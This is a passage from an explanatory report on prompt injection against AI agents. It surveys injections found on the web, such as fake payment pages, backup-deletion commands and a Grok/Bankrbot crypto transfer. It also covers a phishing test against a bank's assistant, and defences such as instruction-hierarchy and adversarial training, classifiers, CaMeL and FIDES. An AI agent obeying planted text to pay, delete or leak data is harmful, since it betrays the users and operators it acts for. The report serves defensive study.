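| Payments | A transfer the bank is still holding | A settled transfer to an attacker |
| Deletion | Anything with a current backup | The only copy, and work done since the last backup |
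| Disclosure | Nothing, though a new password makes a leaked one useless | The secrecy of the information |
| Publication | The original page or post, by taking it down | Control over copies, and over what readers have already done |
| Changes to access rights | The earlier permissions | Whatever the new holder took or changed in the meantime |
| Physical setpoints, the target values for equipment such as a refrigerator or pump | The earlier value | Physical effects, such as spoiled medicine |

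The consequences of changing access rights or a physical setpoint may be irreversible, which is easy to miss because an administrator can restore the old setting in seconds. Granting a stranger access to a folder does no damage in itself, but if the stranger copies the folder before anyone notices, revoking access doesn't undo the copying.

### What researchers have found on the open web

In April 2026 Google reported a search for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion web pages. Google's researchers searched for phrases common in injections, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and then checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were false alarms, such as research papers and security articles that quoted an injection to explain it.

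Many of the genuine injections were pranks, attempts to get a business recommended, or efforts to keep AI systems away from a site. Google found a small number that aimed to steal data and several that tried to delete every file on the user's machine. It thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to succeed, and it saw little use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published. Across successive snapshots, malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

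The rise is hard to interpret because Google gives the percentage without the counts. The search also probably missed the more capable attackers, so the low sophistication Google reports is partly a result of how it searched. The search covered neither private email nor most social media, and an injection worded as ordinary company procedure would contain none of the stock phrases.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published the same week by Forcepoint, another security company, describes ten live examples from the company's searches. One gave an agent a PayPal link and the steps to complete a $5,000 payment. Another directed agents to a donation link. A third contained a command to delete what appears to be a backup directory, which would remove the means of recovery along with the files.

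Sewani takes the detail in the $5,000 example as a sign that the attacker meant it for immediate use. It may have been a serious attempt, but other examples in the collection look more like jokes or experiments. One asked the agent to write a poem about corn. The page that Sewani describes as stealing API keys also contained an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking contest. Sewani does not report that any agent obeyed any of the ten examples.

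Palo Alto Networks had found the same PayPal page a month earlier. About a fifth of the injections it detected were meant to destroy data (14.2%) or make unauthorised transactions (6.2%). The largest group (28.6%) was only meant to make the agent produce irrelevant output. These percentages describe intent, and the company says it has limited visibility into which techniques succeed.

According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Sewani suspected some coordination because several sites seemed to share a template. Evidence from July 2026 strengthens that suspicion. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* traces a group of scam sites to one GitHub account with ten repositories, each linking to a site that targets agents. One of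 those sites is a running-shoe shop that Palo Alto Networks had listed in March as a single case. Someone was therefore running several of these sites together, even if their methods were simple.

One of the sites posed as documentation for a Python software library. Hidden text presented a $3 licence fee as the normal way to fix an error, so that an agent trying to finish a programming task would pay it. Zscaler tested the page, without real money, on an agent that had a payment tool and no spending limit. Four of the 26 models tested made the payment: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack can therefore work on some models when no other safeguard blocks the payment, but an agent with no spending limit is an easy target.

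The payments of $1 to $5 may be meant to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' usual spending limits, a Zscaler research director told SC Media for *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. If so, a cap on each payment would limit each victim's loss, but the scam could still profit from many victims. It is unclear whether any agent has paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier attacks.

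Criminals have also begun selling prompt injection tools. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint saw sellers developing and advertising them on closed forums. Cybersecurity Dive gives a price of $150 a month for injections embedded in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations. The advertisements show that sellers expect buyers, but they don't show that the tools work. By October 2026, hidden instructions had also appeared in ordinary phishing emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the email security company Barracuda had found messages designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

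### A transfer and a near miss

Reports of injected text causing a real loss are much rarer than reports of the text itself. In May 2026 an X user reportedly obtained about $200,000 in cryptocurrency through Grok, xAI's chatbot, and Bankrbot, a separate agent that can move funds between crypto wallets. Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* gives the sequence:

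1. The attacker sent a digital membership token to the wallet associated with Grok. This gave Grok permission to make transfers through Bankrbot that it could not make before.
2. The attacker asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code and pass the result to Bankrbot.
3. The translated message was an order to transfer three billion tokens of a cryptocurrency called DRB, and Bankrbot carried it out.
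4. The attacker sold the tokens and deleted their X account.

The account comes from a gaming site that relies on another outlet for the details, so the sum and the exact mechanism are uncertain. If the account is right, the attack combined two targets from the table, since a change to access rights made the payment possible. It also mixed the channels, because the attacker addressed Grok as a user, but the transfer order reached Bankrbot from Grok, which Bankrbot was set up to obey. A check for suspicious wording in the original request might have missed the order, which was in Morse code until Grok translated it.

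The near miss happened in a security test at Bunq, a Dutch digital bank whose app has an assistant that answers questions about a customer's account. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe how their company, Blue41, sent a customer account €0.02 with an injection in the payment's description field. When the customer asked for recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could then present a personalised phishing message inside the bank's app.

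This is the vendor's account of its own work, and no customer lost money. The customer would have made the payment after receiving what looked like advice from their bank, so the assistant did not need to make an irreversible call. A rule that blocks unauthorised tool calls would not catch this attack, although the payment could be just as hard to recover as one made by the assistant.

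## First view: train the model to refuse injected instructions

The earliest place to stop an irreversible call is the model that proposes it. Proponents of this view want to train the model to treat a planted instruction as text from someone without authority and carry on with the user's task.

### The case for putting the defence in the model

Hostile and harmless text can have the same wording. An invoice, for example, includes an instruction to pay a certain sum by a certain date. If the clerk has asked the accounts assistant to pay that supplier, the assistant needs the instruction as information. If the clerk only asked for a summary of the morning's emails, paying would be unauthorised. A filter that looks for commands cannot separate the two cases, because they differ in what the clerk asked for, but the model has both the request and the invoice in its input.

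A trained model would also need less upkeep. An operator who relies on fixed rules has to write them for each tool and revise them when the tools change. A model that reliably ranked instructions by source would protect every tool, including ones the operator adds later.

A model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing, since the user is the attacker. In indirect injection, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE*, an agent that stops at the first suspicious sentence leaves an honest user's work undone. The agent has to ignore the planted text and still use the genuine data around it.

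OpenAI comes close to this view. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls alignment "the primary lever" against misaligned behaviour and describes monitoring as an additional layer. That statement covers much more than injection, but the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes resistance to injection in the same training, which aims at judgement that carries over to new situations. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic relies on training alone. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

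### Teaching a model to rank its instructions

OpenAI introduced training for the instruction hierarchy (operator, then user, then tool output) in 2024. Its researchers built the training data in two parts, for instructions that agree and instructions that conflict:

1. They took a request with several parts, such as a poem, in Spanish, 20 lines long, and a good response to the whole request.
2. They split the request into separate instructions, placed these at different levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to produce the original response. This teaches the model to follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits with the higher-ranked ones.
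3. For conflicts, they used other language models to write attacks, including injections. They then trained the model to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples together with ordinary ones. It became much more robust, even against some attacks unlike those in its training. That result is now dated because the model mostly answered questions. gpt-oss-20b was also trained to follow the same ranking, but when He, Wang and colleagues tested it, an automated search with up to 248 attempts per task hijacked it in 37 of 40 tasks.

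Two academic methods, StruQ and SecAlign, train for the same behaviour in different ways. StruQ uses the actions that a model should take on clean data as the correct answer, and trains the model to take the same actions when the data contains an injection. For an agent, the training minimises

`−Σ log π(aₜ | H′ₜ)`

where `aₜ` is the action from the clean run at step `t`, `H′ₜ` is the history with the injection in it, and `π` is the probability the model gives to that action. SecAlign instead pairs two responses to the same contaminated input, one that serves the user and one that obeys the injection, and trains the model to prefer the first. The model therefore learns from examples of the mistake as well as examples of correct behaviour.

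Both methods used injections that researchers wrote by hand or from templates, but real attackers aren't limited to templates. The same automated search could hijack 7 of 40 tasks on a small Llama model, and Meta-SecAlign, a later version, only reduced this to 5.

### Training against automated attackers

Developers now use other models to write the injections, which gives them far more examples than people could write. The usual procedure, called adversarial training, has four steps:

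1. An attacker model receives a goal, such as sending a private file to a stranger, and writes an injection. The developer places it in a tool observation in a simulated environment.
2. The attacker earns a reward if the agent carries out the goal. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, improves the attacker over many rounds.
3. The developer collects the injections that worked.
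4. The developer trains the agent on tasks that contain those injections, mixed with clean tasks.

One common reward for the agent in step 4 is

`r = Φ_user × (1 − Φ_attack)`

where `Φ_user` is 1 if the agent completed the user's task and 0 otherwise, and `Φ_attack` is the same for the attacker's goal. The agent scores 1 only if it finishes the user's work without doing the attacker's. An agent that refuses everything scores 0.

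In late 2024, OpenAI acknowledged that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that failed. It tried to fix this in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) by also rewarding the attacker for attacks that differed from its earlier ones. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an attacker that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in its browser agent, so that the company could fix them first.

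GPT-Red followed in July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes a system that sends a prompt, reads the response and adjusts its next attempt. OpenAI trained it alongside a varied group of defending models, so that each side faced an improving opponent. The test scenarios listed by The Hacker News (2026) include fraudulent payment instructions, theft of cloud credentials and switching off two-factor authentication, so OpenAI's tests covered some irreversible losses. OpenAI says the training used as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, trained with GPT-Red's help, failed one-sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark as the model released four months earlier.

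TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that a technique called Fake Chain-of-Thought succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against Sol. The technique seems similar to the forged-reasoning attack that Ye and colleagues studied. Training can evidently prevent most attacks of a kind the developer knows about. GPT-Red also attacked a vending-machine agent in an OpenAI office and got it to offer an item worth over $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order.

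### Marking and screening untrusted text

Some defences help the model without changing its weights. Spotlighting marks text from outside sources, for example by wrapping each tool observation in special delimiters, so the model can more easily distinguish it from the user's request. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the tool output. Input classifiers are separate models that check each observation before the main model reads it and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. Companies combine these methods. For example, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses spotlighting alongside a product called Prompt Shields.

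He, Wang and colleagues compared several of these defences with their own trained model, using Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, as the agent. The table shows results averaged over five fixed attacks from AgentDojo and elsewhere, each run on 420 pairings of a user task with an attacker goal.

| Defence | What it does | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
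| None | Nothing | 33.3% | 44.5% |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool output as untrusted | 29.1% | 43.3% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 17.1% | 49.1% |
| PromptGuard | Classifies tool output | 10.3% | 25.5% |
| PIGuard | Classifies tool output | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| PIPETTE | Trains the model itself | 0.5% | 57.9% |

Spotlighting made almost no difference against an attack that forged chat formatting, which succeeded 45.7% of the time with spotlighting and 46.2% without. PromptGuard stopped every attack of two types that used familiar override phrases, but missed 31% of attacks of another type, which used knowledge of the agent's tools. When either classifier flags an email, the agent loses the whole email, including the facts it needed.

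PIPETTE's developers ran this comparison themselves, using a very small model. Spotlighting may do better with a larger model that follows the markings more reliably.

A classifier can also read the model's internal activations instead of the text, as Ye and colleagues' classifier does. An injection reworded to look innocent might still be detectable in the activations, though an attacker who can practise against the classifier may learn to avoid that too.

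Anthropic screens tool results in many of its products with what it calls probes, which flag injected instructions before the model acts on them. It doesn't specify whether the probes run on the text or on the model's activations. In its coding tests, the probes cut the attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 from 0.56% of attempts to 0.18%. The number of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded fell from 13 of 40 to 4.

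### Scores for the models of 2026

Those coding results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July. The card also gives results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark extends the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, adding 28 scenarios in which the attacker tries to cause irreversible harm by stealing data, destroying it, compromising a system or moving money. The testers kept 1,130 of the participants' attacks that worked well across several models.

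A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, 0.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. It also includes OpenAI's figures from September, which are based on a larger set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks.

| Model | Anthropic's report, 1,130 attacks | OpenAI's report, 1,810 attacks |
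|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | not reported |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | not reported |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not reported | 8.5% |

The first column is Anthropic's own comparison, and its results favour Anthropic's models. The test conditions probably did not give Claude an advantage, because Anthropic ran it without additional safeguards but tested competitors' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. Anthropic warns that its result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not comparable, because participants had used that model to develop the attacks.

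The columns are not directly comparable either. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on OpenAI's set than on Anthropic's, so OpenAI's set is probably harder, and Astra's 8.5% would probably be lower on Anthropic's. OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards enabled. Opus 5 is probably still ahead, but only a test of both models on the same attacks would settle it.

Progress has been fast by any of these measures. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attackers had a 33.6% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 4.5 within ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and its competitors did worse. Anthropic has since retired one Gray Swan benchmark because its models were scoring at or near the maximum.

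OpenAI's internal tests show a larger gain. The share of indirect attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so failures fell by a factor of 18, compared with about three on the Gray Swan attacks. The measures differ, since the internal test scores single queries and the Gray Swan test scores 15 attempts. But the internal attacks come from GPT-Red, whose approach OpenAI also used to train Astra, so the Gray Swan result is probably a better guide to how Astra handles attacks from other people.

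For direct injection, OpenAI reports that users who tried to override higher-ranked instructions succeeded 0.01% of the time with Astra, compared with about 0.05% with Sol. These tests cover users who try to exceed what the operator allows, but not an intruder in the clerk's session who orders something the clerk is entitled to order.

### Browser agents with and without safeguards

Anthropic also tested its models as browser agents in 129 environments that it kept out of training. Professional red-teamers wrote the attacks, and each environment allowed ten attempts.

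| Model, with extended thinking | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments with at least one success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |

Auto mode combines the probes with a second classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. The Decoder's article explained that Opus 5's zero attack success rate in browsers depends on auto mode, although its headline suggested that the model may have solved injection there. The software around the model may account for much of that result, because auto mode also stopped every attack on Mythos 5, which had failed almost a third of the time on its own. The second classifier works outside the model that reads the hostile text, so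 these results don't show that training alone is enough.

### Why fixed attacks overstate security

Anthropic's card warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give false confidence, because a model may resist familiar patterns and still fail against new ones. In the card's own results, Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, but attackers in the browser test succeeded against Mythos 5 about 30 times as often. An operator who used the benchmark to choose a browser agent would have picked the more vulnerable model. The difference may come partly from the browser setting and not only from the attacks, but either way the benchmark ranking did not hold in the browser test.

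Attackers in the coding and computer-use tests could refine their attacks, but the coding attacker did so on earlier models, and its attacks were then transferred to Opus 5. An attacker who adapts to Opus 5 itself may do better. But Anthropic notes that a real attacker usually doesn't know the exact setup and risks detection with every attempt.

When a loss is permanent, the attacker's success rate also has to be very low. The firm in the earlier example needed to cut it to about 1 in 2,000 per attempt. On the Gray Swan benchmark, about 1 in 500 attacks on Opus 5 succeed. Testers picked the benchmark's attacks because they work, so ordinary attackers would probably do worse. But even the browser result, in which none of 1,290 attempts succeeded, can't establish a rate of 1 in 2,000. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 430, at 95% confidence.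 Showing a rate below 1 in 2,000 would take about 6,000 attempts with no successes, and more if the attempts resemble each other.

*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) says that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases, but that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible. The second claim is plausible for the current architecture, but less clearly so for a different one.

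### Does training on more attacks help?

In November 2026, a news report by Zorz (2026), *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, cast doubt on adversarial training. It said that agents trained on a larger collection of successful attacks were easier to hijack. *PIPETTE*, the study behind the report, compared them with agents trained on a smaller collection, so the finding does not mean that they were easier to hijack than agents with no such training.

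He, Wang and colleagues ran two existing attacker programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. They then trained copies of the model on each set of injections and tested them on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three kinds of attack that neither copy had seen. When they used reinforcement learning for this training, the most effective of the three attacks hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's injections in 19 tasks and the other copy in 11.

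The researchers repeated the comparison with a different training method and a second model. Training on PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four cases. Except in the first case, the differences were only one or two tasks out of 40, which could easily be chance. Zorz adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the percentages overstate how often an ordinary task would fail.

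They attribute this to the attackers repeating themselves. Once a program finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn more rewards by rewording the trick than by looking for another. Both programs had measures to encourage variety, but these compared wording, which a program can change by altering capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The agent then trains on thousands of versions of a few tricks and remains vulnerable to others.

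To test this, the researchers used a language model to describe how each successful injection worked, and reduced the descriptions to a small dictionary of recurring strategies. They then scored from 0 to 1 how well the dictionary explained attacks that the programs had not produced. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving early on. Their own program adds a reward for new strategies:

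`r_new = Φ_attack × (1 − ES)`

The score `ES` measures how well the existing dictionary explains the new injection. An attack earns this extra reward only if it works and the dictionary explains it poorly. The program reached a score of about 0.6, and agents trained on its collection did better in all four cases. With reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, the worst attack hijacked 8 of the 40 tasks.

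Its collection was also the largest of the three, with 8,299 injections. A larger collection alone therefore doesn't make an agent weaker, and variety probably matters more. The evidence for variety is only suggestive, because the collections differed in other ways and a language model did the scoring.

The study also measured what training costs the user. A Llama model completed 40% of clean tasks before training and only 15% after StruQ-style training on RL-Hammer's collection. The researchers suspect that such models learn to stop whenever data contains anything that sounds like a command. Their own method first trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the latest observation contains an instruction and whether the planned call serves the user's request. It then scores each word the agent produces:

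`log [π(word | told to ignore the injection) / π(word | told to obey it)]`

Training gives a higher reward to words that become more likely when the model is told to ignore the injection. The agent can therefore learn which part of its reasoning went wrong, whereas an ordinary reward indicates only that the whole run failed. The Llama model trained this way completed 41% of clean tasks. Against three models, attackers allowed about 250 attempts per task still succeeded in up to 4 of the 40 tasks.

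It is unknown whether GPT-Red repeats itself in the same way. OpenAI trained it against varied defenders, and Astra improved against attacks that people wrote for Gray Swan's competitions, which suggests that some of what Astra learned from GPT-Red applies to attacks from other sources.

### False facts and careless actions

Even a model that ranked its instructions perfectly could make an irreversible mistake, because it can still use tool output as information. In the data-flow attack on the accounts assistant, the attacker needs to supply only a false account number, not an instruction. PIPETTE allows observations to supply data for a goal the user has authorised, but not to authorise a new goal. The user has authorised paying the supplier, so a payment to the attacker's account would pass the check. A capable model might still find a sudden change of bank details suspicious, but it would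 need to know about fraud as well as how to rank instructions.

OpenAI's tests of ordinary office work suggest how often a model makes this kind of mistake. They use ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, and measure unintended outcomes rather than resistance to injection. Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions was 6.8%, compared with 38.0% for Sol. When OpenAI gave Astra a written policy on when to ask the user for approval, that rate fell to 4.3%, but its rate of data leaks barely changed, going from 4.3% to 4.5%. OpenAI designed the tests to be difficult, so these rates don't represent everyday use. But an attacker can deliberately create the same kind of confusion without writing anything that a model trained to resist commands would recognise as a command.

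## Second view: assume the model is compromised and enforce limits outside it

A false fact or a confusing set of permissions can lead even a well-trained model to propose a harmful call. Supporters of the second view therefore design the system as if the model will propose whatever call the attacker wants (the compromised-model assumption), and they rely on ordinary software to refuse the calls that must not happen.

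Engineers already treat many components this way. A bank's server checks every request from a customer's phone app, because a criminal may have altered the app. For an agent, the check should happen just before the harness executes a call. A small program called a reference monitor compares each proposed call with fixed rules and allows or blocks it. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) traces the idea to a 1972 study for the US Air Force.

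This approach suits irreversible actions because repeated attempts gain the attacker little. Training lowers the chance `q` that an unauthorised call executes, but an attacker who sends 100 emails still gets 100 chances. If a monitor instead blocks every payment that doesn't match a listed invoice, the fake £9,000 order fails every time, however the attacker words it, so `q` is zero for that attack. This is true only if the rule is right and the code has no vulnerabilities, but the firm can examine both before it deploys the agent.

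OpenAI comes close to the first view but accepts part of this argument. Its security guidance for businesses calls for authorisation controls that remain effective when agents are "mistaken or misaligned".

### The comparison with SQL injection

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made the case for this view in December 2025. Prompt injection was named after SQL injection, which programmers can prevent by keeping commands separate from data. David C argues that this remedy has no equivalent in a language model, which only predicts the next token from the text so far. Training a model to rank its sources, marking untrusted text and scanning for attacks all try to add this separation to a technology that lacks it. He concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as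 programmers can fix SQL injection.

He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model will remain vulnerable. Designers should therefore assume that an injection could do as much harm as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools, and should use safeguards that don't rely on a language model to limit what those tools can do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, it may not be a good use of a language model.

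The argument shows that current models offer no guarantee, but it gives little evidence of how often they fail. An operator whose agent can only take reversible actions might reasonably accept the 0.2% attack success rate per attempt that Anthropic reported for Opus 5. The argument is stronger for a firm that can't recover its £9,000, because it needs to rule the payment out, not just make it rare.

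David C also recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of any party whose text it processes, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. The accounts firm would never let a stranger make payments, so its assistant would lose `send_payment` as soon as it read a stranger's email. That would stop both indirect attacks in the earlier example, but it would also stop the legitimate payment, because the supplier's account number arrives by email. Much of the work that takes this view tries to keep the protection while still letting the firm pay the invoice.

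A blocked call also serves as a warning. David C expects attackers to need several tries to perfect an attack, so an operator who logs failed calls may notice the attempts before any loss occurs, rather than in a review the next morning.

### Which capabilities to combine

People who assemble agents from ready-made tools usually can't write a monitor, but they can choose the tools. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises them never to combine three capabilities in one agent:

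- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside world.

With all three, an attacker can plant text that makes the agent fetch private data and send it out. A tool that loads an image or offers the user a link to click can be enough to leak the data. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such leaks, including ChatGPT, Slack and several versions of Microsoft's Copilot. The vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route the data took out, which is a limit outside the model. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security.

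The accounts assistant has all three capabilities. It reads the firm's invoices, reads strangers' emails, and could send data out in the reference field of a payment. But the trifecta rule covers only disclosure. An agent that cannot send data out can still delete the firm's invoices if it follows planted instructions.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse injections reliably, the rule allows an agent at most two of three properties within one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally (quoted in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two*, 2025). An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions (Blockchain.News, *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced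 AI Security*).

Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the most serious consequences and doesn't promise that an agent with only two of the properties is harmless. The protection depends on what counts as a sensitive system. An agent that reads strangers' text and can delete files has only two of the properties if the operator doesn't consider the files sensitive, but their owner may disagree. Splitting the work into two sessions also needs care. If one session summarizes the emails and a second reads the summary and makes payments, the summary may carry the attacker's text into the second session.

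### Six ways to restrict an agent

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give developers more detailed guidance. They think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can give reliable guarantees, so they describe six patterns for agents that give up the ability to do arbitrary tasks. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

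| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | In the user turn, choose any action on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes the list of calls before it reads outside data | Change the contents of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document wrongly classified |
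| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Corrupt the values that the second model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which software then runs on the untrusted data | Corrupt the values that the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the first call, but not the reply |

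Plan-then-execute would protect the accounts assistant from the email about deleting invoices, because `delete_file` isn't in the plan, but it wouldn't protect against the false account number.

The map-reduce pattern limits what an injection can do by restricting what the model that reads untrusted data can return. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, an agent searches a folder for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file marked as an invoice, but could have achieved the same by sending a real one.

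### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, April 2023) proposed splitting the work between two models. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and others at Google and ETH Zurich, 2025) turns the idea into a full system called CaMeL. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) wrote that he had seen alarmingly little progress towards a robust solution in the two and a half years before CaMeL.

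Suppose the clerk asks the accounts assistant to pay invoice 417. A CaMeL-style agent would handle the request in four stages.

**1. Planning.** A privileged model reads the clerk's request and nothing else. It writes a short program:

```
invoice = list_invoices(number = 417)
message = read_email(sender = invoice.supplier)
account = reader("Find the account number", message)
send_payment(to = account, amount = invoice.amount)
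```

**2. Reading.** Software runs the program line by line. `reader` is a second, quarantined model with no tools. It receives the supplier's email and returns an account number. The privileged model never receives the email or the number, only the name `account`.

**3. Labelling.** The interpreter, the software that runs the program, records where each value came from. According to TechSpot, it uses a stripped-down version of Python and tracks which values came from untrusted content. Here, `invoice.amount` comes from the firm's own records and `account` from an email.

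**4. Checking.** Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call and its labels against a policy. If a sensitive argument comes from an untrusted source, the interpreter can block the call or ask the user to confirm.

The control-flow attack fails at the second stage. The email about deleting invoices reaches only the quarantined model, which can't call `delete_file`, and the program contains no such call. Even if the quarantined model follows the email's instructions, the worst it can do is return a wrong account number.

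In the data-flow attack, the quarantined model returns the attacker's account number, and the program would pay it if nothing checked the label. A policy that allows payments only to accounts from trusted sources blocks this payment, but it also blocks the legitimate one, because the real supplier's number came by email too. The label records where the number came from, not whether it is correct. The firm could solve this by keeping its own register of suppliers' accounts and having the program look the number up there. The assistant could then pay without asking anyone, though someone still has to write the policy and keep the register accurate.

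CaMeL gives no protection against the direct attack, because it trusts the clerk's request. If an intruder adds a fake £9,000 order to the clerk's message, the privileged model will write a second payment into the program, with an account number that CaMeL treats as trusted. A rule that every payment must match an invoice would still stop that payment, since the rule doesn't depend on who appears to be asking.

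### FIDES: labels on everything the agent reads

CaMeL fixes its plan in advance, so it can't handle a request such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", where the agent has to read the list to know what to do. FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), gives the agent more freedom. It labels each piece of data with its integrity, either trusted (`T`) or untrusted (`U`), and its confidentiality, the set of people allowed to read it.

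When the agent derives new data `z` from `x` and `y`, the software calculates the new label from the old ones:

`label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)`

The symbol ⊔, called the join, combines two labels into one at least as restrictive as either. For integrity, `T ⊔ U = U`, so anything derived partly from an untrusted email is untrusted. For confidentiality, the join keeps only the readers allowed by both labels. If the clerk and the manager may read an invoice, and the manager and the payroll officer may read a salary file, only the manager may read a summary of both. Following labels through later steps is called taint tracking.

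The software then checks each proposed call against two main policies:

- **Trusted action:** the agent may make a consequential call only if nothing untrusted has influenced the decision to make it. The operator can require the same of particular arguments.
- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send data `d` to recipients `R` only if all of them may read it, written `R ⊆ readers(d)`.

The second policy doesn't prevent injection by itself. Planted text could still make the agent email an invoice to the manager for no reason, but not to a stranger.

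In a simple version of this scheme, the conversation history takes on the label of everything in it, so after the agent reads one untrusted email, the first policy blocks every consequential call for the rest of the session. FIDES avoids this by storing any tool result that would taint the history and showing the model only a variable name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or to a quarantined model without seeing the contents. If it opens the variable, it can no longer make calls that require a trusted context.

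As a compromise, when a task depends on what the data contains, the agent can ask the quarantined model a question it must answer with yes or no, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. An attacker who controls the email can control the answer but can't put instructions in it, so an operator may decide to let the agent act on it. That is probably safe for a calendar entry. It is riskier when the answer alone decides whether an irreversible action happens, for example when the firm releases a payment if the model answers that the supplier has delivered the goods.

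FIDES can also still leak confidential information. It controls the data that the agent copies into a call, but not what an observer can infer from which calls the agent makes. If the agent sends a message only when a confidential balance is above some level, sending it reveals something about the balance, whatever the message contains. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding most calls to public tools after the agent had read anything secret.

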